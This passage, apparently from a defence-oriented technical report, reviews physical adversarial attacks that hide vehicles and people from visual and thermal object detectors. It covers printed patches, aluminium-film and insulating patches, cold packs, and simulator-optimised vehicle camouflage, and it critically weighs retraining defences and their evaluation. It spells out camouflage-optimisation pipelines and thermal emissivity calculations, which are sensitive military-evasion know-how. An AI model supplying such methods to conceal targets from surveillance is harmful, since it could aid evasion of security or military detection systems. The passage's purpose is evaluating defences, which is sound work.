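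Nobody had designed the black-and-white patches to escape the patch detector. An attacker could do so by adding the patch detector's score to the quantity that the program minimises, alongside the penalties for unprintable colours and sharp edges. Van Etten didn't try this, but the result with the two patches suggests that it would work against a detector trained on ten examples. Methods that look for general signs of a patch, instead of learning particular patches, have not done much better. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested one called PAD, which compares how parts of an image compress and how much information they share with their surroundings. It missed one of two patches on the street, although the attacker had not designed the pattern to evade it.

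The patch detector does make the attacker's task harder. In Van Etten's tests, larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find, so an attacker who has to fool both detectors may need a weaker pattern. A developer could make the task harder still by training the patch detector on new patches designed to evade it. This is also adversarial training, and it leaves open how well the detector would handle patterns it hasn't seen. The enemy could also lay printed sheets on empty ground, so that the patch detector draws operators' attention to places with no vehicles.

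## Thermal infrared detectors and heat patterns

The printed patches that Du and colleagues put on car roofs would barely show up in a thermal image, which records heat rather than colour. Researchers have instead attacked thermal detectors with heaters, insulation, cold packs and metal film. Some have also retrained detectors to resist these attacks, but nearly all of that work was on detecting pedestrians.

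### Why colour vanishes and metal film does not

The radiation M that leaves an opaque surface is

M = σ · ( e · T⁴ + (1 − e) · Tₛ⁴ )

Here T is the surface's temperature in kelvin, e is its emissivity, between 0 and 1, and σ is a physical constant. Tₛ is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects, such as the ground or the sky. The higher the emissivity, the more of the radiation leaving the surface comes from its own heat rather than from reflection.

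Most paints and inks have a similar, high emissivity at thermal wavelengths, so a pattern in many colours appears as one shade of grey in a thermal image. Sunlight can make the pattern partly visible, because dark paint absorbs more light than pale paint and becomes warmer.

*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.8 for a car's body and 0.1 for aluminium film. If a running engine warms a panel to 40 °C and the surroundings are at 10 °C, then by the formula the bare panel appears to be at 35 °C and the film on it at 13 °C. If the car has stood overnight and the panel is also at 10 °C, both appear to be at 10 °C and the pattern disappears. Under a clear sky that radiates as if it were at −40 °C, the pattern returns on the roof of the cold car, where the bare roof appears to be at 2 °C and the film at −33 °C. A camera records only one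 band of wavelengths, so real readings would differ somewhat.

Insulation slows the flow of heat from the engine to the outer surface, so the covered area looks cool while the engine runs. In strong sun the pattern can reverse. The thin outer layer of the insulation heats up quickly because the heat can't drain into the hull, so the covered area looks warmer than the steel around it.

An attacker has less freedom in designing a heat pattern than a painted one, because heat spreads sideways and blurs fine detail, the image has one brightness channel instead of three colours, and each material produces roughly one grey level. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, therefore fixed the grey level of their insulating material and used a program to choose only the patch's shape and position.

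### The published attacks

The board of small bulbs described earlier needs a power supply and adds a heat source, which is a drawback for anyone hiding from a thermal camera. Insulating material avoids both problems. Wei and colleagues cut patches from aerogel, a light insulating material. Each patch took about half an hour to make, compared with about ten hours for an earlier suit of insulating clothing.

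Other attackers use packs that stay warm or cold for hours. The pastes in *HOTCOLD Block* sit in a fixed grid of nine cells and work only from the front. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, placed seven blocks freely on the front, back and side of a person, hot ones at 53 °C and cold ones at 24 °C. *Adversarial Infrared Curves* (2023) uses two bent strips of cold material. These methods compute a new pattern for each image or pose. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, instead searched for one arrangement of curved cold patches that would hide any pedestrian. They call this the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA).

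Zhu and colleagues changed emissivity instead of temperature. They cut five stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear of a car from aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. Each sticker cost about 20 US cents.

The table gives the success rates in physical tests.

| Attack | Target and setting | Share of attempts that hid the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulating patch | Person at 4 m, within 30 degrees of the front | 83 to 95 |
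| Insulating patch | Vehicle, 750 video frames | 92.8 |
| Hot and cold blocks | Person at 3.8 to 8.6 m, seven angles | 41 to 100 |
| Two cold curves | Person at 4.8 to 8.4 m | 67.2 |
| UPPA | Person at 4.8 to 8.4 m | 92.6 |
| Aluminium film | Two real cars, various angles and distances | 91.5 |

The vehicle result from Zhu and colleagues is better supported than the one from Wei and colleagues. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier infrared attacks on vehicles, including that of Wei and colleagues, used model cars without engines and worked only within about 30 degrees of one viewing direction. The 750 frames also come from one video, so they amount to far fewer than 750 independent trials. Zhu and colleagues used two real Mercedes cars and included comparisons. The detector missed the cars in 6.2% of cases when they had randomly shaped stickers and in 0.7% when they were bare.

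Vehicles may be harder to hide than people with small cold objects. In digital tests on six detectors, the cold curves hid an average of 76.8% of pedestrians but only 42.5% of vehicles, possibly because two thin strips cover less of a car than of a person.

### Retraining on cold patches

Hu and colleagues tested a defence against UPPA in a 2026 study. They digitally added the cold patches to thermal images and retrained a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector on five of these images for every ordinary one. They then attacked the retrained detector in two ways.

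In one test, the researchers reused the pattern they had computed against the original detector. It had hidden 86.21% of pedestrians from that detector but hid only 28.16% from the retrained one. This test represents an enemy who has already fitted patches when the defender updates the software. In the other test, they computed a new pattern against the retrained detector, and it hid 36.89%. This second test is the better measure of robustness and represents an enemy who has a copy of the updated detector and time to make new patches.

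A determined attacker could probably exceed 36.89%. The search used only the detector's confidence scores, without gradients, and improved 50 candidate patterns over 10 rounds. On another dataset, the same search hid 62.4% of pedestrians from an ordinary detector, while the best of a set of random patterns hid 55.4%, so the search added little. A somewhat larger pattern hid 78.3% there, but Hu and colleagues report neither a test of larger patterns against the retrained detector nor that detector's clean accuracy. The test was also small. The decimals of the two results fit 103 or 206 pedestrians, so the gap between them is 9 or 18 people.

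Three other studies retrained a pedestrian detector and attacked it again, also digitally.

| Attack | Images added in training | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPPA, old pattern | UPPA patterns | 86.2 | 28.2 |
| UPPA, new pattern | UPPA patterns | 86.2 | 36.9 |
| Two cold curves | Random curves | 94.8 | 39.6 |
| Hot and cold blocks | Random blocks | 49.2 | 14.9 |
| Insulating patch | One-step pixel changes | 93.6 | 64.6 |

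Adversarial training did worst against the insulating patch, where the training images least resembled the attack. Wei and colleagues cite the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues as their form of adversarial training in that test. Similarly, in the radar experiments, training on pixel changes gave little protection against reflectors. But Wei and colleagues also tested the strongest attacker, which had full access to the detector's gradients, so either the mismatch or the stronger attacker could explain the result.

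The experiments with random curves and blocks raise another doubt. Random reflectors seldom fool a radar classifier, so they make poor training material. Random heat patterns should not make good training material either, unless they are already almost as effective as the worst patterns. The random blocks were, hiding 44.6% of pedestrians, against 49.2% for blocks in positions that the program had chosen. The program's search was limited to about 1,000 attempts per image, and it used 902 on average against the retrained detector, so it mostly ran out of attempts.

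Attackers with access to gradients found patterns that worked much better than random ones. The insulating patch hid 93.6% of pedestrians when its shape and position were computed and none when both were random. For the film on real cars, the figures were 91.5% and 6.2%. Training on random patterns would seldom include any this harmful, so the drops in the table may not hold against such an attacker.

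### Random patches and a "patch" label

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for random patches. Its method, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), pastes squares of random size, angle and position into the training images. Some squares are black, some are filled with noise, and some show the covered part of the image with light and dark reversed. The detector also learns to report patches as a separate class of object from humans. Training takes no longer than usual.

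For comparison, they trained another detector on patches recomputed every 15 epochs to fool it, which took five times as long. The table gives average precision (AP) in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random patches | Random patches and "patch" label | Computed patches and "patch" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.0 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
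| Patch of random noise | 64.4 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| Hot and cold grid | 36.2 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 74.3 |
| Finely textured patch | 20.7 | 50.9 | 79.0 | 76.4 |
| Second dataset, unaltered | 98.2 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Second dataset, insulating patch | 50.1 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

POD doubled AP against the hot and cold grid and did about as well as the slower method. It also withstood the finely textured patch, a digital attack that no heat material could reproduce, without having trained on it. Strack and colleagues conclude that the published infrared attacks are weaker than their inventors believed. Their figures support this for the grid, which lowered POD's score only four points more than random noise did. Most of the remaining loss therefore probably came from covering the person.

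POD's performance against new attacks is less clear. Strack and colleagues simulated all the patches digitally and do not say whether they recomputed them for each retrained detector. They made 97 insulating patches, one for each image in the second dataset, which suggests that they reused the same patches throughout. If so, the 91.3% corresponds to the easier of the two UPPA tests.

They also claim that POD improves accuracy on ordinary images, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The gain is 1.6 points of AP on 84 test images with 154 people, roughly equivalent to detecting two or three more people. This is larger than the variation between the five runs, but every run used the same test images, so the runs can't show whether the gain would hold on others. There was no gain on the second dataset, which has 97 images.

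The paper's explanation doesn't fit the table either. It says the varied patches taught the detector more features of the human body, but training with the same patches without the "patch" label gave an AP of 91.9%, no better than ordinary training. At most, the results show that POD didn't make detection worse on these images.

Retraining against the hot and cold blocks of 2023 produced a larger gain, from 90.7% to 95.4% on 301 test images. But on its training images, the retrained detector improved only from 90.1% to 91.3%. Detectors seldom do better on new images than on their training images, so the test images were probably easy. Retraining against the cold curves raised clean AP by 0.2 points. All three experiments used street images from one FLIR dataset and kept only people more than 120 pixels tall, far larger than most targets in a military image.

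### Simulated infrared and a weak attack

Researchers partly funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory reported in 2020 that adversarial training improved infrared classifiers on both clean and attacked images. They presented the work as relevant to military surveillance, but they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which they turned grey, adjusted for contrast and blurred to imitate infrared. They trained a small eight-layer network and a larger ResNet, then trained both again with images altered by PGD. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this second round.

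| Network and images | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Small, colour | 55 → 75 | 10 → 50 |
| Small, simulated infrared | 49 → 60 | 11 → 46 |
| ResNet, colour | 92 → 94.6 | 14.6 → 85.7 |
| ResNet, simulated infrared | 75.8 → 83.1 | 12.2 → 69.1 |

The networks also improved on real thermal images of ships, by 11 and 6 points on unaltered images and by 40 and 58 points under attack.

The attack probably explains much of the gain under PGD. A ResNet that keeps 85.7% accuracy under PGD would be 12 points more robust than the record network of 2024, so the PGD attack of 2020 must have been much weaker than the one used on the record network, or the researchers must have tested the networks on altered images that no longer matched the weights. The size of the dataset doesn't explain these gains, since CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images.

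Longer training could account for the gain on unaltered images. A network that scores 49% or 55% on CIFAR-10 is not fully trained, and the second round gave it more practice on the ordinary images as well as the altered ones. The researchers describe no comparison network that had the same extra training without the attack. Grey photographs also don't record heat, so a hot exhaust looks like any other dark pipe, and even a sound result would be weak evidence about thermal images of vehicles.

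### Vehicles that warm up and cool down

None of these experiments retrained a land-vehicle detector against heat patterns. A person's skin stays near one temperature, but a vehicle can be cold all over, hot over the engine, or warm on the side facing the sun. Rain cools it, and around dawn and dusk it can match the ground's temperature, so a detector can miss it even without an attack. To cover three engine states, three kinds of weather, and both day and night, a developer needs 18 versions of each view before adding any patches.

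Zhu and colleagues built their 3D heat model from photographs of one car with its engine running. They randomly varied the brightness of the stickers to allow for changes in surface temperature, but this does not cover a car that has cooled overnight, as the worked example shows.

Existing military thermal data cover only some of these conditions. The US Army's night-vision laboratory recorded a large database of vehicles, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2, at distances of 1,000 to 5,000 metres by day and night. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), the database also contains weather records and the targets' temperature differences, but only researchers in NATO countries have access. A developer could use those records to check whether robustness depends on temperature.

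According to *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020), the vehicles drive in circles in front of the camera, so their engines are running and the data probably include no cold tanks. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) adds that the backgrounds hardly change and that successive frames are almost identical. A random train-test split would therefore inflate both clean and robust accuracy, as it can on MSTAR. *YOLOatr* (2025) includes a stricter test, in which the detector trains on vehicles at shorter distances and is tested on vehicles at longer ones.

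The database also uses mid-wave infrared, at 3 to 5 micrometres, while the camera behind the FLIR street images records longer waves, around 10 micrometres. Reflected sunlight is much stronger in the mid-wave band, so a shiny film that looks dark at night can look bright by day. Training on dark patches alone would leave out the bright ones. POD's reversed squares cover both cases in principle, but Strack and colleagues tried them only on people.

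Changing temperatures are a problem for attackers too. *AdvDyn* (2026) lists fixed patterns and drifting temperatures among the weaknesses of existing infrared patches and proposes a patch whose emissivity can switch during use. A crew could adjust such a patch as the engine warms up, and a detector trained only on fixed patterns would face changes missing from its training images.

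## From flat patches to painted vehicles

Most of the printed and thermal patches in the last two sections cover only part of a person or vehicle. Paint can cover a whole vehicle, so developers need to know whether a detector trained on patches will also find a fully patterned vehicle. The most direct experiment used patterned clothing, and it suggests that training on patches alone doesn't work, since the detector's AP was below 2% against two such patterns. A better way of choosing the patches, together with faint noise over the whole image, raised AP to between 56% and 60%. However, the experiment covered only people, and vehicles differ from people in ways that matter to a detector.

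### What a patch leaves uncovered

The one-square-metre sheet that Du and colleagues put on car roofs would cover little more than 1% of a tank's top and sides, which measure about 75 square metres if the tank is treated as a box 7 metres long, 3.5 metres wide and 2.4 metres high. The detector could still use the gun, turret and tracks. Training on patches encourages the network to rely on whatever the patch doesn't hide, because doing so lowers its loss. A pattern over the whole vehicle spoils most of those features and leaves the outline, the windows and the wheels or tracks.

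A flat patch also appears half as wide from 60 degrees off its axis and about a sixth as wide from 80 degrees, and the camera can't see it from behind the vehicle. If paint covers the whole vehicle, some of it always faces the camera. But the camera then sees several panels at different angles, and curved panels stretch or squeeze the pattern. The attacker has to find colours that work in all these views, including views where a tank's turret has turned relative to its hull.

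One side of a painted hull may also be in the sun while another is in shadow, so the same paint produces very different pixel values in a single photograph. Fine detail blurs with distance, as it does for aerial patches. To reproduce all this, a developer needs a 3D model of the vehicle rather than a flat picture pasted onto a photograph.

### Simulating a painted vehicle

Simulators such as CARLA, built for self-driving research, draw realistic vehicles in many kinds of weather. But they aren't differentiable, so a program can't use gradients to calculate how to change the paint to lower a detector's score. Early attackers instead used trial and error or trained a network to imitate the simulator. Later ones use a differentiable renderer, which draws a 3D model and also calculates how each pixel would change if a point on the vehicle's surface changed colour.

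Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, combined the two. They computed a pattern that hides an Audi E-Tron from the YOLOv3 detector, and improved the method later that year in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*. The improved version works as follows:

1. **Pictures.** CARLA produces 32,768 pictures of the car in 16 kinds of weather, which combine four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. The camera views the car from eight directions, four elevations and four distances between 5 and 20 metres, with small random shifts.
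2. **Drawing.** The renderer wraps the current pattern around the 3D model and draws the car from the same camera position. The program stores the pattern as a flat image in which each point belongs to one spot on the bodywork, like the paper cut-out for a model car.
3. **Light.** A separate network looks at the original picture of the car and estimates how light, shadow and fog affect each pixel. The program applies these effects to the newly drawn car.
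4. **Pasting.** The program puts the car back into its background and randomly varies size, position, brightness and contrast.
5. **Scoring.** For each box the detector draws, the program multiplies its overlap with the true position, its confidence that the object is a car, and its presence score. It keeps the highest product in the picture. A box with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.65.
6. **Update.** The gradient runs back through the detector, the light effects and the renderer to the pattern. The program changes the pattern to lower the score, with a small penalty for abrupt jumps in colour.

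Zhou and colleagues tested the computed pattern on six detectors in weather that the program hadn't used. The program had access to only one of the detectors. The car's average AP was 72.9% with normal paint, 59.1% with a random pattern and 8.4% with the computed one, so covering the bodywork with random colours explains only a small part of the effect.

The quality of the simulation strongly affected how well the camouflage worked. In the original 16 kinds of weather, the full method reduced AP to 8.2%, compared with 20.1% for a pattern computed without the light network and 23.3% for one computed in a single kind of weather. A developer who simplified the simulation to save time would therefore train the detector against weaker camouflage than a competent enemy could design.

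### Why the simulation is expensive inside training

Zhou and colleagues run through their pictures four times to compute one pattern for one vehicle and one version of the detector. This takes about 131,000 simulated images, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the detector. An epoch of ordinary training on the photo collection MS-COCO, which has 118,287 training images, takes about as many passes.

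The detector changes as it learns, so the developer has to keep updating the pattern. Recomputing it once per epoch would require about twice as many training passes, or nearly 18 times as many with 15 types of military vehicle, not counting rendering. Running the full search before every weight update, with 16 images per batch, would increase the work about 8,000-fold.

A developer could save most of this by keeping the last pattern and adjusting it by a few steps, at the risk that it doesn't keep up with changes in the detector. The light network doesn't depend on the detector, so it needs training only once per vehicle, which takes about eight hours at the speed Zhou and colleagues report. A version already trained on other objects adapted to a Nissan Patrol in 10 epochs instead of 51. Their objects were cars, boats, an aircraft and simple shapes, so a tracked vehicle with a turret might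 take longer, and the developer would need an accurate 3D model of it.

### Patches and faint noise together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, avoid the 3D simulation. They train detectors on ordinary photographs that contain strong changes in small areas and faint changes everywhere:

1. **Placement.** For each labelled object, there is a 50% chance that the program puts a square patch near the centre of its box. The patch's side is 28% of the box's diagonal, so it covers 16% of a square box.
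2. **Selection.** The program divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where a change affects the detector's loss most.
3. **Strong changes.** Pixels in those squares may move by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels.
4. **Faint noise.** Every pixel in the image may move by up to 4 levels.
5. **Update.** The program reuses gradients as Shafahi and colleagues did, with eight passes over each batch.

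PBCAT places patches without trying many positions for every object. For an image of ten vehicles, with ten positions and ten PGD steps per vehicle, the method of Wu and colleagues would need 200 pairs of forward and backward passes to alter the image. PBCAT needs one pair per update. Training a Faster R-CNN detector with PBCAT on eight graphics cards took 44 hours, compared with 34 hours for training against faint noise alone.

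Li and colleagues give two reasons for expecting this mixture to work against patterns that cover a whole body. First, faint noise can cover the whole area and leave the object recognisable, while strong changes over a large area can erase it. They found that training went badly when they enlarged the patch too much. Second, the noise covers places where the patches never appear, which matters because an enemy may put a pattern anywhere.

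They tested the detectors on people, using one patch and two clothing patterns, and computed each attack separately for each defended detector. The patch tests used photographs. For the clothing tests, they placed a 3D model of a dressed person in 130 background scenes. The table gives AP in percent for Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Printed patch | 3D person, no attack | Repeating pattern | Camouflage-style pattern |
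|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, finds and removes patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC, limits extreme values inside the network | 96.8 | 53.0 | 81.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| AD-YOLO, learns to detect patches | 90.0 | 39.0 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Zhang and Wang's training on the worse of two attacks | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Earlier faint-noise training (AdvOD) | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
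| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training, and none kept more than 6% AP against either clothing pattern. One of them, AD-YOLO, teaches a detector to label patches, as the infrared method does, but a pattern that covers the whole body may not look like a patch on something else. PBCAT kept more than half its AP against both patterns, although neither had appeared in training, and lost 0.8 points on unaltered photographs of people. On the unattacked 3D person, it scored six points higher than the ordinary detector.

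The most direct evidence on flat patches comes from Li and colleagues' tests of parts of their method. A detector trained on whole square patches without noise had an AP of 1.6% against the repeating pattern and 0.8% against the camouflage-style one. But it also scored only 35.4% against the printed patch, slightly below a detector with no defence. The training may have worked badly, so the result can't show how well a detector that does resist patches would cope with clothing.

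Faint noise doesn't explain all of PBCAT's gain either. Adding it to the square patches brought AP against the two clothing patterns to 24.9% and 19.5%, lower than AdvOD reached with noise alone. The large improvement came when the program kept only the most sensitive small squares. With half of them kept, AP against the repeating pattern was 60.2%, but it fell to 19.0% with 70% kept and to 43.7% with 30% kept. If Li and colleagues picked the setting from these results, the headline figures are somewhat inflated, because they tuned and tested on the same attacks.

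Results also varied between detectors. Against the repeating pattern, PBCAT reached 55.1% on the FCOS detector but only 16.8% on DN-DETR. Against the camouflage-style pattern, it reached 26.0% on FCOS and 56.8% on DN-DETR. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family, which appears in most of the vehicle studies, because their method starts from a base network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and no such network was available for YOLO.

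These tests include vehicles only as some of the classes in MS-COCO. Under small computed patches, average AP over all the classes was 18.4% for the ordinary detector, 30.7% for AdvOD and 37.8% for PBCAT. Li and colleagues don't give separate figures for vehicles, and they put the large patterns only on people. A vehicle is rigid, which should make it easier to recognise than folding cloth, but it has no face or hands for a detector to recognise. The RAUCA and PBCAT teams have both published their code and used Faster R-CNN trained on MS-COCO, so someone could compute RAUCA's camouflage against the PBCAT detector in the simulator, without painting a vehicle.

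### A tank, and a detector retrained on its own camouflage

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) comes closer to the military case because it covers a tank as well as cars and pedestrians. Its tank dataset contains 900 images of one tank model, with six images for each combination of five sizes, six directions and five ranges of camera elevation. That total is far smaller than the tens of thousands of images that Zhou and colleagues made for one car.

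The attack targets the detector's base network as well as its final output. The program compares the features of three pictures: the painted vehicle, the same vehicle without the pattern, and the scene with no vehicle. It changes the pattern to move the painted vehicle's features away from those of the original vehicle and towards those of the empty scene.

Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training with this camouflage makes detectors more robust. The figures for that experiment and for the tank are in an online supplement, and the paper itself does not mention testing the retrained detector on any other camouflage. As with the cold patches on pedestrians, a test on the old pattern alone would be weak evidence. In the team's own results for undefended detectors, a car pattern computed against RetinaNet succeeded in 90.3% of attempts on that detector but only 20.2% on YOLOv5. Testing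 the claim properly would require a pattern computed against the retrained detector and another from a different method, such as RAUCA.

### Printed patterns on scale models

Scale models are a cheap way to test paint. Zhou and colleagues printed six patterns, stuck them on 1:12 models of the Audi and took 576 photographs of each in sunlight, shadow and dim light. The table shows the car's AP in percent, averaged over the six undefended detectors.

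| Pattern | Simulator | Scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 75.1 | 92.4 |
| FCA, an earlier method | 45.2 | 74.4 |
| ACTIVE, the best earlier method | 22.0 | 49.7 |
| RAUCA, improved version | 8.2 | 44.8 |

The best pattern removed nearly nine tenths of the AP in the simulator and about half on the model. The detectors did better on the plain model than on the simulated car, so part of the difference comes from easier pictures. RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE also shrank, from 14 points in the simulator to 5 on the model.

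Zhang and colleagues tested *PhyCamo* on a 1:64 model Audi, using a pattern computed against YOLOv3. The pattern succeeded in 75.2% of attempts on YOLOv3, down from 96.7% in the simulator, but its success rate on Mask R-CNN rose from 69.1% to 80.1%. They give no error rate for the car without the pattern in this trial, so the rise may reflect photographs that were harder for the detector, but simulated success rates clearly aren't an upper limit on physical ones.

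Yu and Chopra ran a similar test on armoured vehicles in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a 2022 technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center. They altered the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of the M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and the M1064 mortar carrier, photographed them with a smartphone and used the pictures to study how such changes affect a neural network. They call the work an initial foray. It produced training and test images, trained networks and mocked-up adversarial examples, which other researchers could use to test a defence.

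A photograph taken one metre from a 1/35 scale model has the same perspective as one taken 35 metres from the real vehicle. To imitate a view from one kilometre, the camera must be about 29 metres from the model. Dust and haze don't shrink with the model, though, and misplacing the pattern by one millimetre corresponds to an error of 3.5 centimetres on the real hull. Researchers can therefore use scale models to compare patterns quickly, but not to determine how well a pattern works on a battlefield.

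### A full-size car

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a real Peugeot 307 in matt film printed with an adversarial pattern. Their paper, *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They photographed the car 394 times, with and without the film, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up, with the car facing north, south, east and west in turn. The table shows the percentage of cars that three undefended detectors missed, first without the pattern and then with it.

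| Detector | Simulator | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 → 59.5 | 31.6 → 19.8 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 4.7 → 10.5 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 → 63.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

The pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 31 percentage points in the simulator and 13 on the real car. For RT-DETR, the increase was 50 points in the simulator and 2.5 on the real car. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car slightly less often than the bare one. The effect didn't decline steadily from simulation to reality, because the pattern made the scale model easier for YOLOv5 to detect.

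Di and colleagues attribute the weak effect to losses in transferring the pattern, outdoor conditions and the strength of the detectors. The transfer losses were large, and a careful enemy could avoid some of them. The pattern had been designed for another car and against YOLOv3. Di and colleagues had to stretch and cut it to fit the Peugeot, then enlarge it from a version made for a model car at about 1/24 scale. They also photographed the bare and wrapped cars about a week apart, so weather and light may account for some of the differences.

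The effect seemed even weaker in the evening photographs, where YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the wrapped cars, but Di and colleagues report no evening figures for the bare car. SSD missed none of the wrapped cars in the evening but 14.1% of the bare ones by day, which suggests that the evening pictures were easier.

The pattern may work better from a drone, because the camera sees mostly the painted roof and few wheels or windows. In 26 overhead pictures, detectors labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. However, Di and colleagues show examples instead of rates and don't report how the detectors labelled the bare car from above. These were general-purpose detectors trained on MS-COCO, and they might mislabel an ordinary car from that angle too.

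RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from the US Department of Defense's AI systems. It concluded that many are infeasible to design and deploy because they require too much knowledge and depend on impractical means of attack.

### Measuring a defence against real paint

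A weak attack can make a useless defence look good. Suppose a retrained YOLOv8 detects a camouflaged car in 90% of photographs. The retraining may have made no difference, because the ordinary YOLOv8 detected Di and colleagues' wrapped Peugeot in 89.5%. Only a comparison of both detectors on the same photographs, of the bare vehicle as well as the painted one, can show whether the retraining helped and how much accuracy it lost on the bare vehicle.

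Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because physical attacks are usually weaker, so a detector that withstands digital attacks should withstand physical ones too. This is reasonable when the physical attack is a degraded copy of the simulated one, but less safe when the simulation leaves something out, such as a glossy surface or mud over part of the pattern. A detector trained on simulated paint might also learn to recognise rendering flaws that no real vehicle would have, such as a slight mismatch in light between car and background. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' five-colour design hid far more vehicles in the better of two renderers, which suggests that a crude simulation can make an attack look weaker than it is.

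Li and colleagues tested their PBCAT detector on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing, indoors and outdoors. It found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them. The comparison is fair because both detectors were run on the same videos, but Li and colleagues give no counts. The makers of the clothing supplied the videos, so the patterns were not designed to fool the PBCAT detector.

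Each new pattern tested on a full-size vehicle requires a new wrap. Di and colleagues report that the high cost of wrapping a car limited how many trials they could run, and the film took about a week to print and fit. A developer on a normal budget will be tempted to photograph one painted vehicle and reuse the pictures for every later version of the detector, but this tests only resistance to the old pattern. A cheaper way to test new patterns would be to compute one against each version in the simulator, print it on a scale model, and wrap a full-size vehicle only for the final version.

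The number of photographs also limits what such a trial can detect. If about 200 of Di and colleagues' photographs show the wrapped car, YOLOv5 missed it in about 34 and the newer YOLO11 in about 15. YOLO11 missed the bare car at a rate of about 9 in 200, so a defence that removed the pattern's entire effect on YOLO11 would let it find the car in about six more photographs. That is too few to tell apart from chance, especially since all the photographs show the same parked car.

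## Why robustness fails to carry over to new attacks

A trial with a real wrapped car tests a detector against one printed pattern, but an enemy can print others. Robustness measured in one test can fail to carry over to the next for several reasons. The network may have trained for so long that it resists attacks only on its training images. The enemy may use a kind of attack that training left out, or compute a new attack against the finished model. Developers can easily prevent overlong training. To defend against new attacks, they usually train on many kinds at once, which helps only partly.

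### Training for too long

Training an ordinary network for longer tends to maintain or improve its accuracy on new images, so developers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training can reduce accuracy on attacked test images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a budget of 8/255 and tracked accuracy under ten-step PGD. On test images, accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first cut the size of the weight updates. It then dropped to 48.6%, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

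The table shows robust accuracy in percent on four sets of photographs, at its best and averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline also affects networks trained on strong attacks with many steps.

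The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother training schedules, networks of different sizes, penalties on large weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied a lot from one epoch to the next.

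Early stopping also explains much of the apparent progress. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers took as a clear improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, while plain PGD training stopped at its best point reached 56.8%. They chose that point using the test images, which makes the figure slightly too high, so a developer should choose it using a separate set. On MSTAR, a randomly chosen set would hardly help, because neighbouring images are nearly identical. Images from another depression angle or site would reveal the overfitting better.

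### Two permitted sets that overlap in part

Early stopping does not help a network against a kind of attack it was not trained on. An image with only two pixels can be drawn as a point on paper, with changes to one pixel measured sideways and changes to the other measured upwards. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 4 levels can reach any point in a square around the image, including the corner (4, 4). An attacker who may change the pixels by a total of up to 6 levels, divided between them in any way, can reach any point in a diamond, including the tip (6, 0). The two shapes overlap in the middle, but the square's corners and the diamond's tips each lie outside the other shape.

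Suppose training against the square puts the border between "tank" and "lorry" where the first pixel has changed by 5. The whole square is safe, but the tip (6, 0) crosses the border. Training against the diamond might instead put the border where the two changes add up to 7. This protects every tip, but the changes at the corner (4, 4) add up to 8, so the corner crosses the border. A border that clears both shapes must lie further from the image, where there may be pictures of lorries.

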